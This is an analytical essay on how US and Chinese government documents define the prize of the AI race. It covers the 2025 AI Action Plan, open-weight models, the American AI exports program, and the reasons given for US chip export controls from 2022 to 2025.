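# How US and Chinese government strategy documents define the prize of the AI race

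## What a "prize" is and how to read a strategy document for it

The United States and China both publish plans for leading the world in artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known American plan is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and the main current Chinese texts are the AI Plus policy and the 15th Five-Year Plan. Officials and journalists often call the rivalry a race, but the two governments are not consistent about what the prize is. Here, "prize" means whatever a state expects to have if it leads in AI and to lack if its rival leads. Policy depends on which prize a government has in mind. A government that hopes for more productive factories has reason to spread cheap AI as widely as it can, while one that hopes for a decisive weapon has reason to restrict access to its best systems.

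An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers (parameters, or weights) that a company sets by training on large amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model through an online service, so it can refuse service to a customer or a whole country. The developer of an open-weight, or open, model publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Training and running models both take computing power, or compute. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) counts the chips, data centers and electricity that a lab runs as compute, and notes that compute used to serve customers is not available for research.

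### Four things a leader might win

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, US security analysts Kahl and Mitre count five AI races between the US and China. One is a race to the bottom on safety, which both sides should want to avoid. The other four each correspond to a different candidate prize.

Economic adoption is the spread of AI use through firms, public services and households. The gain is higher productivity in places such as warehouses and hospitals. Kahl and Mitre think the United States is behind China in adopting AI in physical industries such as manufacturing, because China leads the world in installing industrial robots and its government sees automation as an answer to an aging workforce. A country can win this prize without having invented the best model, because it can adopt one developed elsewhere.

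Military advantage is different, because it only exists relative to an opponent. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the most extreme version, in which AI could neutralize an adversary's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a leak-proof missile defense. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts even with superintelligent AI behind them. A less extreme version is faster intelligence analysis, quicker decisions and more autonomous equipment. How much a military gains from these depends heavily on its own bureaucracy. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, points out that the US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for national security use.

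Leadership in general AI means being first to build a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Rendall and colleagues define general AI as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and they use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond that. General AI counts as a prize of its own because AI that does AI research could improve itself quickly, and some writers think the first country to build it could dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues think racing for this would be very dangerous, and they judge that China does not yet appear determined to do so.

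The governments' own texts add a fourth prize, other countries' dependence on one's technology and standards. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, speaking as the White House's AI adviser: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." The stack is the whole chain of chips, data centers, models and standards, and the people who build on one country's stack form its ecosystem. Open models complicate this prize. They spread easily. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of scientific papers, found that among 2026 papers relying on a single model family, Chinese-developed models made up 61 percent of the open-weight choices. Most of those were Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Together, such choices can shift which country's tools science relies on, even if the scientists don't care about openness or China. But a user who runs a model locally depends less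 on its maker, who cannot switch off a downloaded copy. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats this reduced dependence as an attraction of open models for a country under technological pressure. The remaining ties come from updates, surrounding software and habit, so an open model probably brings wide but fairly weak influence.

### The prize as a gap

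Each of these prizes is the gap between what a state has if it wins, $W$, and what it has if it loses, $L$, so its value is $V = W - L$. This differs from the total value of AI, so a country could expect enormous benefits from AI and still face a small $V$ if the loser would enjoy nearly all of them too.

A simple contest shows why the gap is the number that matters. Two equal states spend efforts $x$ and $y$, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Economists call this a Tullock lottery, after Gordon Tullock's work of 1980; *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) gives it as the best-known contest in which extra effort improves the odds without guaranteeing the result. The first state's expected payoff is

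$$L + V\,\frac{x}{x+y} - x.$$

A state adds effort until one more unit raises its expected gain by one unit, which happens when $Vy/(x+y)^2 = 1$. The states are alike, so $x = y$, the condition becomes $V/(4x) = 1$, and each puts in $x = V/4$. The loser's consolation $L$ affects effort only through the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the winner gets 100, made up of 40 in commercial gains, 30 in military advantage and 30 from general AI, and the loser gets nothing. Each state spends 25, so together they spend half the value of the prize competing for it. Now suppose that open models let the loser get 30 in commercial gains while the winner still gets 100. $V$, the gap between winning and losing, falls to 70, and each state spends 17.5. Each state's expected result after costs rises from 25 to 47.5.

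That calculation assumes the loser's 30 doesn't reduce the winner's 100. This is reasonable if hospitals in both countries run the same software, but less so if the 30 consists of sales that the winner's companies would otherwise have made. If all of it did, the winner would have 70 and the loser 30, a gap of only 40.

The result changes again if a government values worldwide use of its own models. Giving away the weights may be the fastest way to achieve that, and a rival who downloads them gets the software but not the users. If each state values having those users at 30, $V$ returns to 100 and the contest is as intense as it was before open models. If each state values them at 50, $V$ is 120 and each spends 30, which is more than it would have spent without open models. The effect of open models on the race therefore depends on which prize a government is after.

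The two states may also want different things. If one sees a gap of 100 and the other a gap of 50, the same method gives efforts of about 22 and 11, and the first state wins two times in three. Graylin believes something like this is happening, with the United States racing toward general AI while China builds up industrial uses.

Gan's model of competing AI labs shows a second way openness can matter. The labs compete for a commercial prize while sharing a risk of catastrophe, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the period from AI that automates coding to AI that beats human experts in every field would then last 69 months instead of 18. Openness doesn't shrink the prize in this model,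 but effort no longer helps any lab win it. In practice, labs release findings after a delay and keep some research private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, which is a serious limitation when applying the result to two governments.

Neither model shows where the value of winning comes from. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries deciding whether to race or pause, sets that value to 1 and measures the harm from losing control of AI against it. This is sensible mathematically, but the two governments disagree about what makes winning valuable, so one has to read their documents to find out what each hopes to gain.

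### How much weight each kind of text carries

An executive order is a US president's written directive, usually to federal agencies. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a report from Congress's research service, that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. A later president can generally revoke it. An action plan is weaker because it lists what an administration intends to do and binds no one until agencies turn it into orders, rules or spending.

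A regulation binds companies, and the agency that issues it prints a preamble explaining the reasons for it. The preamble imposes no duties, but it is often the fullest official statement of what the regulation is for. Agencies normally write it knowing that a court may examine their reasons, though this is less likely for export controls because Congress has exempted most of them from ordinary judicial review.

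*CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a database of Chinese central government directives, puts national laws at the top, with regulations from the State Council (the cabinet) and rules from ministries below them. A State Council "opinion" is not a law. Under the General Office of the CCP Central Committee's *中国共产党机关公文处理条例* (1996), which covers the Communist Party's own documents, an opinion offers views on an important problem and ways to handle it, while a "decision" settles a matter. Later joint rules for Party and government offices, reproduced in CECC's *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, make the "order" the form for announcing major compulsory measures. An opinion is still more than advice. The State Council (2025) addressed its AI Plus opinions to every provincial government and every ministry, and such bodies are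 expected to respond.

A five-year plan carries more formal authority because China's legislature, the National People's Congress, approves its outline. Planners also label some numerical targets as binding on government and others as only expected, so it helps to check which kind a target is before quoting it.

Speeches have no legal force in either country. No agency has to act on Donald Trump's declaration, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A speech by Xi Jinping is a stronger signal, because the Party's general secretary outranks the ministries and officials repeat his phrases in the documents they draft afterwards. An essay in a Party journal such as *Qiushi* is a weaker signal. It shows which arguments the leadership is willing to see in an authoritative outlet, and its weight depends on who signed it.

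Weight also varies from sentence to sentence. Sun and colleagues place Chinese directives on a scale of five signals: outright prohibition, deliberate ambiguity, encouragement of local experiments, authorization, and targets that officials must meet because their careers depend on it. Single words can indicate the signal. Brookings' *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* contrasts "must" (*bixu* or *yao*) with the "should" (*ying*) more typical of policy documents. Teaching material from the University of Würzburg suggests checking whether other documents refer to the one at hand. A text that ministries keep citing has probably changed what they do.

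### Why stated aims can differ from real ones

Part of the reason is audience. *The Real AI Race*, also by Kahl and Mitre in Foreign Affairs, notes that Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" to justify exporting advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Kahl and Mitre credit the controls that keep such chips from China with helping to preserve the American lead. The same phrase can therefore support both selling chips and withholding them. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, found a similar split over the Nvidia chips behind R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. US officials treated the chips as evidence that export controls leaked, while Chinese state media said they showed that the blockade had failed.

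Drafting is another source of distortion. Richards describes how the White House budget office circulates a draft executive order to interested agencies, which argue over the wording, commonly through at least three drafts. The president is seldom directly involved at that stage. The final text may mention military power because the Pentagon asked for it and exports because the Commerce Department did, without anyone having ranked the two. In China, Sun and colleagues argue, central authorities sometimes write ambiguously on purpose to leave local officials room to adapt.

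Companies and politicians also use the story of an AI race to argue against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that Mark Zuckerberg, appearing before the Senate in 2018 over a Facebook data scandal, warned that restricting work on facial recognition would leave America behind China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the race story works as a political tool against regulation, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz's warning not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". People who use the story this way may believe it, but they would have a reason to tell it even if they didn't.

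Readers can test a strategy document's stated goals against its targets, funding and legal force. If a plan opens with a promise to lead in general AI, but then subsidizes factory software, sets a goal for the share of firms using AI and orders nothing about training frontier models, the government is pursuing adoption. Funding is an incomplete guide because military budgets are partly secret. In the United States, private companies also pay for most frontier training, so a small federal budget line is poor evidence that the government doesn't care about it. Insincere statements can still do harm. Liu and Widder describe a loop in which officials use claims about a race to authorize spending and restrictions, and people then cite those measures as proof of the race.

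### Five questions for every text

1. What does the state win? "Leadership" and "dominance" are not answers until someone says in what. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, observes that who is ahead may depend on how one defines the competition, and that the United States tends to define it as a race to general AI.

2. Is the prize a finish line or a position to hold? RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) contrasts a sprint to general AI with a marathon of adoption. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, doubts that even a sprint would end with a medal: the winner would start to receive benefits over time, less the costs of accidents and disruption. The difference turns on whether early leads last. In the simulations behind RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), they fade when rivals can catch up as technology spreads, and compound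 into dominance when feedback passes certain thresholds, for instance when profits pay for infrastructure that rivals can't match. Graylin expects fading, and recalls that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years.

3. Can both sides have it? Two countries can both have productive hospitals. They cannot both supply 80 percent of the world's AI, and neither can have a military edge over the other at the same time as the other has one over it.

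4. What indicator would show success? Sacks's market share is one, and the share of firms using AI is another. A lead measured in months on capability tests would suit a race to general AI. Where officials name no indicator, they can declare victory or alarm whenever it suits them.

5. Where do open models fit? They can be a cheap input for adoption, a leak that hands a lead to the rival, an export that builds an ecosystem, or insurance against losing access to foreign technology. A government may hold several of these views at once, or leave open models out of a text altogether.

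## The US AI Action Plan of July 2025

President Trump ordered the AI Action Plan on January 23, 2025, through Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Dominance is therefore a means to these ends, but the order doesn't explain why human flourishing would need it. The order's definition of AI, taken from an existing statute, covers almost any software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so "AI dominance" could mean a lead in hospital scheduling as easily as a lead in frontier models.

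Trump gave three advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving this. The White House published the plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on July 23. Its introduction carries the names of Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his AI and cryptocurrency adviser; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025) counts more than 90 federal actions in the plan, under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

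### The largest ecosystem

The three officials' main argument for racing is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "set global AI standards and reap broad economic ...". They don't explain the steps in between, but the economic part is easy to reconstruct. Developers write software for the chips and models that most customers already have, which makes those chips and models more attractive to the next customer. Eventually other suppliers have to make their products compatible, so the leader's technical choices become everyone's standard and the leader's companies get the sales.

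The military benefit is harder to explain. A Brazilian bank that uses American models does not directly help the US Army. Its fees might help pay for better models that the army later buys. Washington might also threaten to cut the bank off during a dispute, but that works only if the bank depends on an American online service or a continuing supply of American chips.

Most of the introduction describes what AI will do for Americans in general. It will help them find new materials and drugs, learn in new ways and read ancient scrolls that scholars had given up on. The officials expect an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". Americans could still have nearly all of this if China led, as long as they could buy or copy the results, since a drug works equally well wherever it was invented. The introduction therefore covers the benefits of AI at length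 but includes very little about how much better winning would be than losing. Trump comes closer to this in the epigraph, where he writes that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power" and calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which only one country can have.

The officials also compare the AI race to the space race, which they say America won. The comparison suggests a finish line, and the Moon landing of 1969 did more or less settle that contest, although the Soviet Union had already launched the first satellite and the first human, so the Americans had partly chosen the finish line themselves. Competition over an ecosystem has no such endpoint, because customers can leave and the leader has to keep winning them. The officials write in the first sentence that America is racing "to achieve" dominance, which implies a finish line, but a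 few lines later the aim is to "retain" it, which implies a continuing contest.

The AI Action Plan calls itself a "roadmap to victory" but names no indicator that would show when victory had come. It asks agencies to measure several relevant things but sets no targets for them. The Census Bureau already tracks how many firms use AI, and the plan calls for analysis of those figures. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are to compare their own use of AI with that of rival security services. The Commerce Department is to assess the capabilities of American and adversary models and the spread of foreign ones. The White House also expects any lead in capability to be short, since it describes the risks in American frontier models as a preview of what adversaries will have "in the near future".

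### What each pillar would win

The first pillar of the plan, which AGORA's database of AI policy documents reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins by stating that America must have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and must also lead in "creative and transformative application" of them. Far more of the pillar is about application than about building the most powerful systems. Three of the 15 headings contain the word "adoption", and others cover workers' AI skills, manufacturing and the use of AI in science. The heading closest to frontier research, "Advance the Science of AI", has one recommendation, which is to prioritize research into new approaches and reflect that priority in a later strategy.

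Under "Enable AI Adoption", the White House says the bottleneck is "limited and slow adoption of AI, particularly within large, established organizations", and "not necessarily" a lack of models, tools or applications. It gives health care as an example and blames distrust of the technology, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. It proposes test zones where companies can try AI tools under a regulator's supervision, and projects in fields such as energy and agriculture to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks.

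If this diagnosis is right, a lead of a few months in model quality alone is worth little to the economy, because many hospitals aren't yet using last year's models. A country with slightly worse models could get more out of AI if its hospitals were more willing to use them. The government's web summary, also called *America's AI Action Plan*, made the point more strongly before officials reworded the site in 2026: "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth". But the recommendations under the adoption heading aren't purely economic. Two of the four concern rivals, namely the comparison of security services' AI use and the gathering of intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.

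The plan discusses military advantage under its own heading and again recommends adoption as the way to achieve it. The White House writes that the armed forces must "aggressively adopt AI" if the United States is to keep its "global military preeminence". The recommendations are mostly about organization. They call for the Defense Department to list the office and combat-support tasks it can automate, build a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems, and sign agreements that give it priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency. None of them resembles the decisive weapon of more extreme theories, such as a system that finds every enemy submarine. Elsewhere in the pillar, the White House says that nobody can reliably explain why a large model produces a given output, which makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake, and it asks the Pentagon's research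 agency to work on the problem.

Neither "artificial general intelligence" nor "superintelligence" appears in the introduction or in any of the three pillars. The nearest phrases are "increasingly powerful general-purpose models", in a passage about science, and the "vastly expanded capabilities" that AI could have in future, in a passage about securing data centers. The omission is surprising because by the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both declared general AI their goal. It is also hard to reconcile with the view of the Council on Foreign Relations and Graylin that the US is racing to general AI. They may well be right about American companies, and perhaps about what some officials believed. An official who expected general AI soon would certainly want "the most powerful AI systems in the world", but would probably also have written something about who should control the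 first general AI system or what to do if China built it, and the plan doesn't discuss either question.

The second pillar, on infrastructure, would help with any of the four prizes, so it doesn't show which one the White House is pursuing. The same data center can train a frontier model and serve hospitals, for example. The White House says American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built out its grid quickly. It wants faster environmental permits, federal land for data centers and power plants, and more chip factories on US soil. These proposals mainly show that it wants AI infrastructure to be in America and free of adversaries' technology.

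In the plan's third pillar, the prize is mostly other countries' dependence on American technology. The plan says the United States should export its full stack, from chips to applications and standards, to every country "willing to join America's AI alliance". It calls failing to meet foreign demand an "unforced error", because those countries would turn to America's rivals and come to depend on them. In the White House (2025) announcement of the plan, Rubio said the goal was to ensure "that the world continues to run on American technology". The third pillar also calls for stricter enforcement of chip export controls.

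### The open-model section

The AI Action Plan devotes about a page to open models. It says "anyone in the world" can download and modify them, and lists three groups who benefit. Startups can build on an open model "without being dependent on a closed model provider". Businesses and governments can use AI without sending sensitive data to an outside vendor. Academic researchers need access to a model's weights and training data to do rigorous experiments. (Most open-weight releases leave out the training data, so part of this last benefit comes only from a smaller group of fully open models, a distinction the plan doesn't make.) All three benefits are forms of adoption that are possible because users no longer need the developer.

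The White House then writes that America needs "leading open models founded on American values" because open models could become global standards in academic research and some areas of business. It adds, "For that reason, they also have geostrategic value." This repeats the introduction's argument about ecosystems in more modest terms. A graduate student who learns on an American model may later build a company on it, and other people's tools will then have to work with it.

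On the question of who decides, the White House is clear. Whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government's job is to provide a "supportive environment". Five recommendations follow:

- Develop spot and forward markets for computing power, so that startups and academics need not sign long contracts with the big cloud companies.
- Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot program.
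- Build a permanent organization to run that program.
- Publish a new national research strategy for AI.
- Bring interested parties together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

Only the last one mentions open models. The others would help people who might train or study them, but none funds an open frontier model or gives a company a reason to release the weights of its best models. This is a weakness in the section because, if open models have geostrategic value, the whole country benefits while the company that gives away its weights loses sales. A company with a profitable closed model will usually choose not to release its weights, and the White House has left that decision to the company.

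Caleb Withers was one of the researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, who annotated the plan in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). He wrote that Chinese open-weight models were then ahead of American ones in both capability and use, and that correcting this should be the current geostrategic priority. A 2024 Commerce Department report had praised open models but declined to rule out future restrictions on them, and Withers thought the plan arguably left that possibility open too.

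His comment supports reading the section as describing a way to win the prize. Some users will run downloaded models whatever Washington does, because their data must stay on site or because they don't want a foreign supplier who can cut them off. Closed American models can't compete for these users. If there is no good open American model, they will use a Chinese one, and habits and software will develop around it.

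The section can also be read as showing that open models make the prize less exclusive, whatever the White House intends. The independence it recommends to American startups is equally available to Chinese startups and the People's Liberation Army. Michael Depp, another of the CNAS researchers, wants the government to support people who retrain Chinese open models to remove the Communist Party's talking points and censorship. Someone in China could retrain an American model to remove its American values in the same way.

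The two readings are compatible, because an open American model can become a standard abroad while also being available to any rival who wants its capabilities. A government should be willing to accept that if it cares mainly about standards, but not if it cares mainly about military advantage, at least for models with serious military uses. The White House wants both to set standards and to keep a military advantage, and it doesn't rank the two goals.

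### Free-riding

The conflict is sharpest at the start of the third pillar, where the White House wants to turn America's lead into a lasting alliance while keeping adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". In economics, a free rider benefits from a good without helping to pay for it, usually because nobody can keep them out. Published model weights are a near-perfect example of such a good, since the developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training and a Chinese laboratory can copy them for almost nothing.

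If the plan is read literally, the White House encourages in the first pillar what it wants to prevent in the third. But the measures in the third pillar deal with advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, and allies who might sell what America withholds, and none of them restricts publishing model weights. In the first pillar, the White House also wants government to help AI companies protect themselves from hackers and disloyal employees. So "free-riding" seems to mean using American hardware and stolen secrets, not using models that American companies choose to give away.

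One could also reconcile the passages by taking "leading open models" to mean the best among open models, not the best of all. If American companies keep their newest systems closed and publish weaker ones, rivals benefit for free only from older work. Several American companies already did roughly this. But it protects a lead only while the published models remain much weaker than the closed ones, and someone has to judge how much weaker they must be. The White House addresses that judgment in one sentence, which says that government and industry should "appropriately balance" the spread of cutting-edge AI against national security but doesn't specify where the balance lies.

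### Exporting the stack

The plan itself is not binding, but Trump acted on three parts of it the day it came out by signing executive orders. They covered permits for data centers, ideological bias in the models that the government buys, and exports of the AI stack. None of the orders covered open models or frontier research.

The export order, number 14320, states priorities more clearly than the plan. In the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), Trump declares that the United States must both lead in "general-purpose and frontier AI capabilities" and get its technologies, standards and governance models adopted around the world. ("General-purpose" models can do many kinds of task, which is a much less demanding standard than general AI.) The stated policy is to extend American leadership and to reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries'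 AI. Under the second aim, Washington gains something whenever a country avoids relying on China, even if American companies earn little from it.

The order required the Commerce Department to set up an export program within 90 days. Companies would form consortia, each offering a package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for particular uses such as farming or medicine. Chosen packages would get priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. According to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases*, Commerce announced the program on October 21, 2025, 90 days after the order. It collected comments from industry over the winter and opened applications on April 1, 2026.

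The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out for applicants what Commerce considers an American package. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should come from the United States, though Commerce can make exceptions. Normally, US persons or companies must also own at least 51 percent of whoever holds the rights to the AI model. The test is easier for open-weight models, since a foreign one can qualify if an American-owned company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. A French open-weight model that an American cloud company handles this way could therefore be part of the American stack.

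Commerce will not accept an open model from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, even if Americans run it on American machines. The rules for hardware are looser: a package may contain some products from Chinese suppliers if the applicants disclose them, although no Chinese company may be a member or subcontractor. The ban on Chinese models makes sense as a precaution against hidden flaws, and also if Commerce regards the origin of a widely used model as part of the prize. But the rule for other foreign models implies that origin matters less than who provides the service, because the provider has the lasting ties to the customer.

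Applications closed on June 30, and the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) put the total at 78. David Fogel, a senior Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected and spoke of "a race America has to win", according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026). Officials worried that they had too few staff to do the work. On November 16 Commerce named the first 33 consortia in the scheme, which it had by then renamed the American SI Exports Program, "SI" being the new official term for AI. In one of the packages, the software company Salesforce offers its cloud system, data management from its Informatica business, and AI agents that run on its own models and other companies' (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). A second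 phase opened for applications on November 30. It is for consortia that form around a single deal, and they need not supply all five layers.

These figures measure how many American companies want to sell, which was never in much doubt. Applicants for the first phase didn't need a foreign buyer. Designation brings introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licenses and referrals for financing, but it doesn't guarantee a license or any money. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. I think this is the right test, and Commerce's rules partly adopt it by favoring proposals where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. Judging whether the program is winning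 the prize in the order would require counting the buyers who chose American technology because of it.

Large sales can also happen outside the program's menu. In late November, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) reported an agreement to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars. But a few days earlier, a new rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) had extended license requirements for such chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil.

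### Disagreements over what the plan is racing for

Commentators have read the plan as describing different prizes. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, reads it as a bid for supremacy in a race with China, with American national security depending on it. The epigraph and much of the third pillar support this reading. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, liked the plan's attention to the use of AI and its "positive benefits", in a collection of reactions that The American Presidency Project reproduces. Business leaders have an interest in a policy that helps them sell software, but the plan's passages on adoption support his reading.

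Sam Howell of CNAS also sees an emphasis on adoption in the plan's approach to workers. She writes that the Biden administration concentrated on the engineers and technicians who build frontier models and run chip factories, while the Trump administration seems more interested in people who can put finished models to use. She thinks the country needs both. Her colleague Janet Egan sees the biggest change in the third pillar. Biden's officials had tried to protect America's lead mainly by limiting chip exports, and their last major rule, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, angered allies by extending the limits to much of the world. Trump withdrew it and treated spreading American technology as a way to lead in its own right.

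The ecosystem has the best claim to be the plan's main prize, judging by the text and by what Trump did first. It appears in the sentence that explains why the race matters, and it was the only one of the four prizes to get its own executive order that July. Adoption at home comes second, with more recommendations but less force behind them. Military advantage appears throughout, usually as a result of the other two. A later order weakens this ranking a little. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Trump aimed at state AI laws that December, presents "dominance across many domains" as a result of AI leadership. This makes dominance one of the goals, whereas in January it had been the means to prosperity and security.

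Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the technology program at CNAS, thinks that calling the goal "dominance" makes it harder to persuade foreign governments to build on American technology. They already worry about depending on American cloud companies, and they have watched Washington use its economic power against trading partners. He would rather the United States offer partnerships that leave allies some control. An open model that an ally runs on its own computers would give it more control than almost anything else in the AI stack, but Washington would have little power to take the model away.

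## The reasons given for US chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's export program helps American companies sell AI abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips those companies need permission to sell. A company that wants to send a listed chip to a listed country applies for a license, and the bureau judges the application under a published policy, usually a "presumption of approval" or a "presumption of denial". The bureau also claims authority over chips that foreign companies make with American software or equipment, which include nearly all advanced AI chips.

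Officials first defended the chip export controls as a way to hold back China's military. Later they spoke of keeping frontier AI under the control of the United States and friendly countries. In 2025, some began to argue for selling China more chips so that its developers would stay dependent on American technology. Each argument implies a different prize. The newer arguments never fully replaced the older ones, so the US government has sometimes acted on several at once.

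### A lead with no upper limit

Three weeks before the first major chip rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a technology summit that the United States had until then used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

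Of the two policies, only a fixed limit becomes more restrictive over time relative to the best chip. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new generation of chips arrives every two years and doubles the best performance. If China may always buy chips two generations old, it can always get a quarter of the best performance. If the limit instead stays at the best performance available on the first day, China's share falls to a quarter after four years and a sixteenth after eight. The rules that followed set fixed limits.

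Sullivan also counted harm to a rival as a gain. He pointed to the controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, which had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and concluded that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries". That makes sense if the prize is a lead over the rival, because setting the rival back widens the lead even if the leader makes no progress.

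Sullivan was less clear about what the lead was for. He said that computing drives economic growth, military modernization and discoveries in virtually every science, so a lead in chips would bring a lead in all three. He did not say how anyone would know that the lead was large enough. In a Foreign Affairs essay written after he left office, he argued that Washington "needs a clear definition of success" if it is to prevail, but his phrase from 2022 doesn't provide one.

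### The military reason

The rule of October 7, 2022 targeted what Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) calls chokepoints, places in the supply chain where America and its allies were far ahead. The law firm lists four: the chips, the machines that make them, parts for those machines, and design software. Under the rule, China could not buy the best AI chips and would find it hard to build its own.

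Commerce's announcement gave mainly military reasons. The department said China used these chips to develop advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military decisions and improve autonomous weapons. It also cited human rights abuses, by which officials largely meant surveillance. The link to weapons was real, because weapons designers have used supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions and hypersonic flight since before the current AI boom.

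Surveillance is a different kind of reason, because limiting facial recognition by China's police may help the people they watch but gives the United States no military or commercial advantage. The clearest prize in the 2022 rule is therefore a military lead. The rule affected much more than military uses, because the same chips can be used to simulate missiles and to recommend products to online shoppers. Officials thought they could not rely on a Chinese buyer's promise of civilian use, so they restricted chips by performance, whoever the customer was, which limited China's whole AI industry.

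The first limit was easy to design around because a chip needed a license only if it was fast both at calculation and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the main American designer of AI chips, sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower data links. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the data-link test and began scoring chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, then its leading AI chip, scores about 15,800. The company made the H20 for China, which scores about 2,400 and needed no license.

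The reasons had also shifted slightly. The 2023 rule, as Gibson Dunn quotes it, warned that China was developing AI models "to further its goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States". The concern was still military, but the bureau now worried about China's AI models as well as the weapons its engineers could design on supercomputers. If models are the danger, the next question is who should have the best ones, and the bureau tried to answer it for the whole world in its next major rule.

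### The Framework for AI Diffusion

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule's preamble cites the 2018 export control law, in which Congress wrote that national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science, technology and manufacturing. By that reasoning, losing a technological lead is a security problem even if a rival has no military use for the technology.

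The bureau then lists the risks of advanced models, which could support military and intelligence work, powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons. The 2022 reason also concerned weapons of mass destruction, but the worry then was a Chinese state with its own weapons laboratories, and in 2025 it included amateurs helped by AI. Preventing an amateur's attack doesn't give America an edge over China, which would also suffer if such attacks became common, so this part of the case is about safety rather than a prize in the race.

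The bureau also expected large benefits for health care, education and food supply, if "validated entities" used the models under secure conditions. It wanted AI to spread, but on American terms, and it divided the world into three groups to achieve this:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan. Companies with headquarters there could buy advanced chips for use in these countries almost freely.
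- Countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia and Iran, and also Macau. The bureau would presume that it should deny them advanced chips, as it already did for China.
- Everyone else, which was most of the world and included Israel, Singapore and several members of NATO. These countries could buy chips up to a limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, allowed each country in the last group to import chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A government that gave Washington certain assurances could get up to twice as many. A single buyer could also import 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

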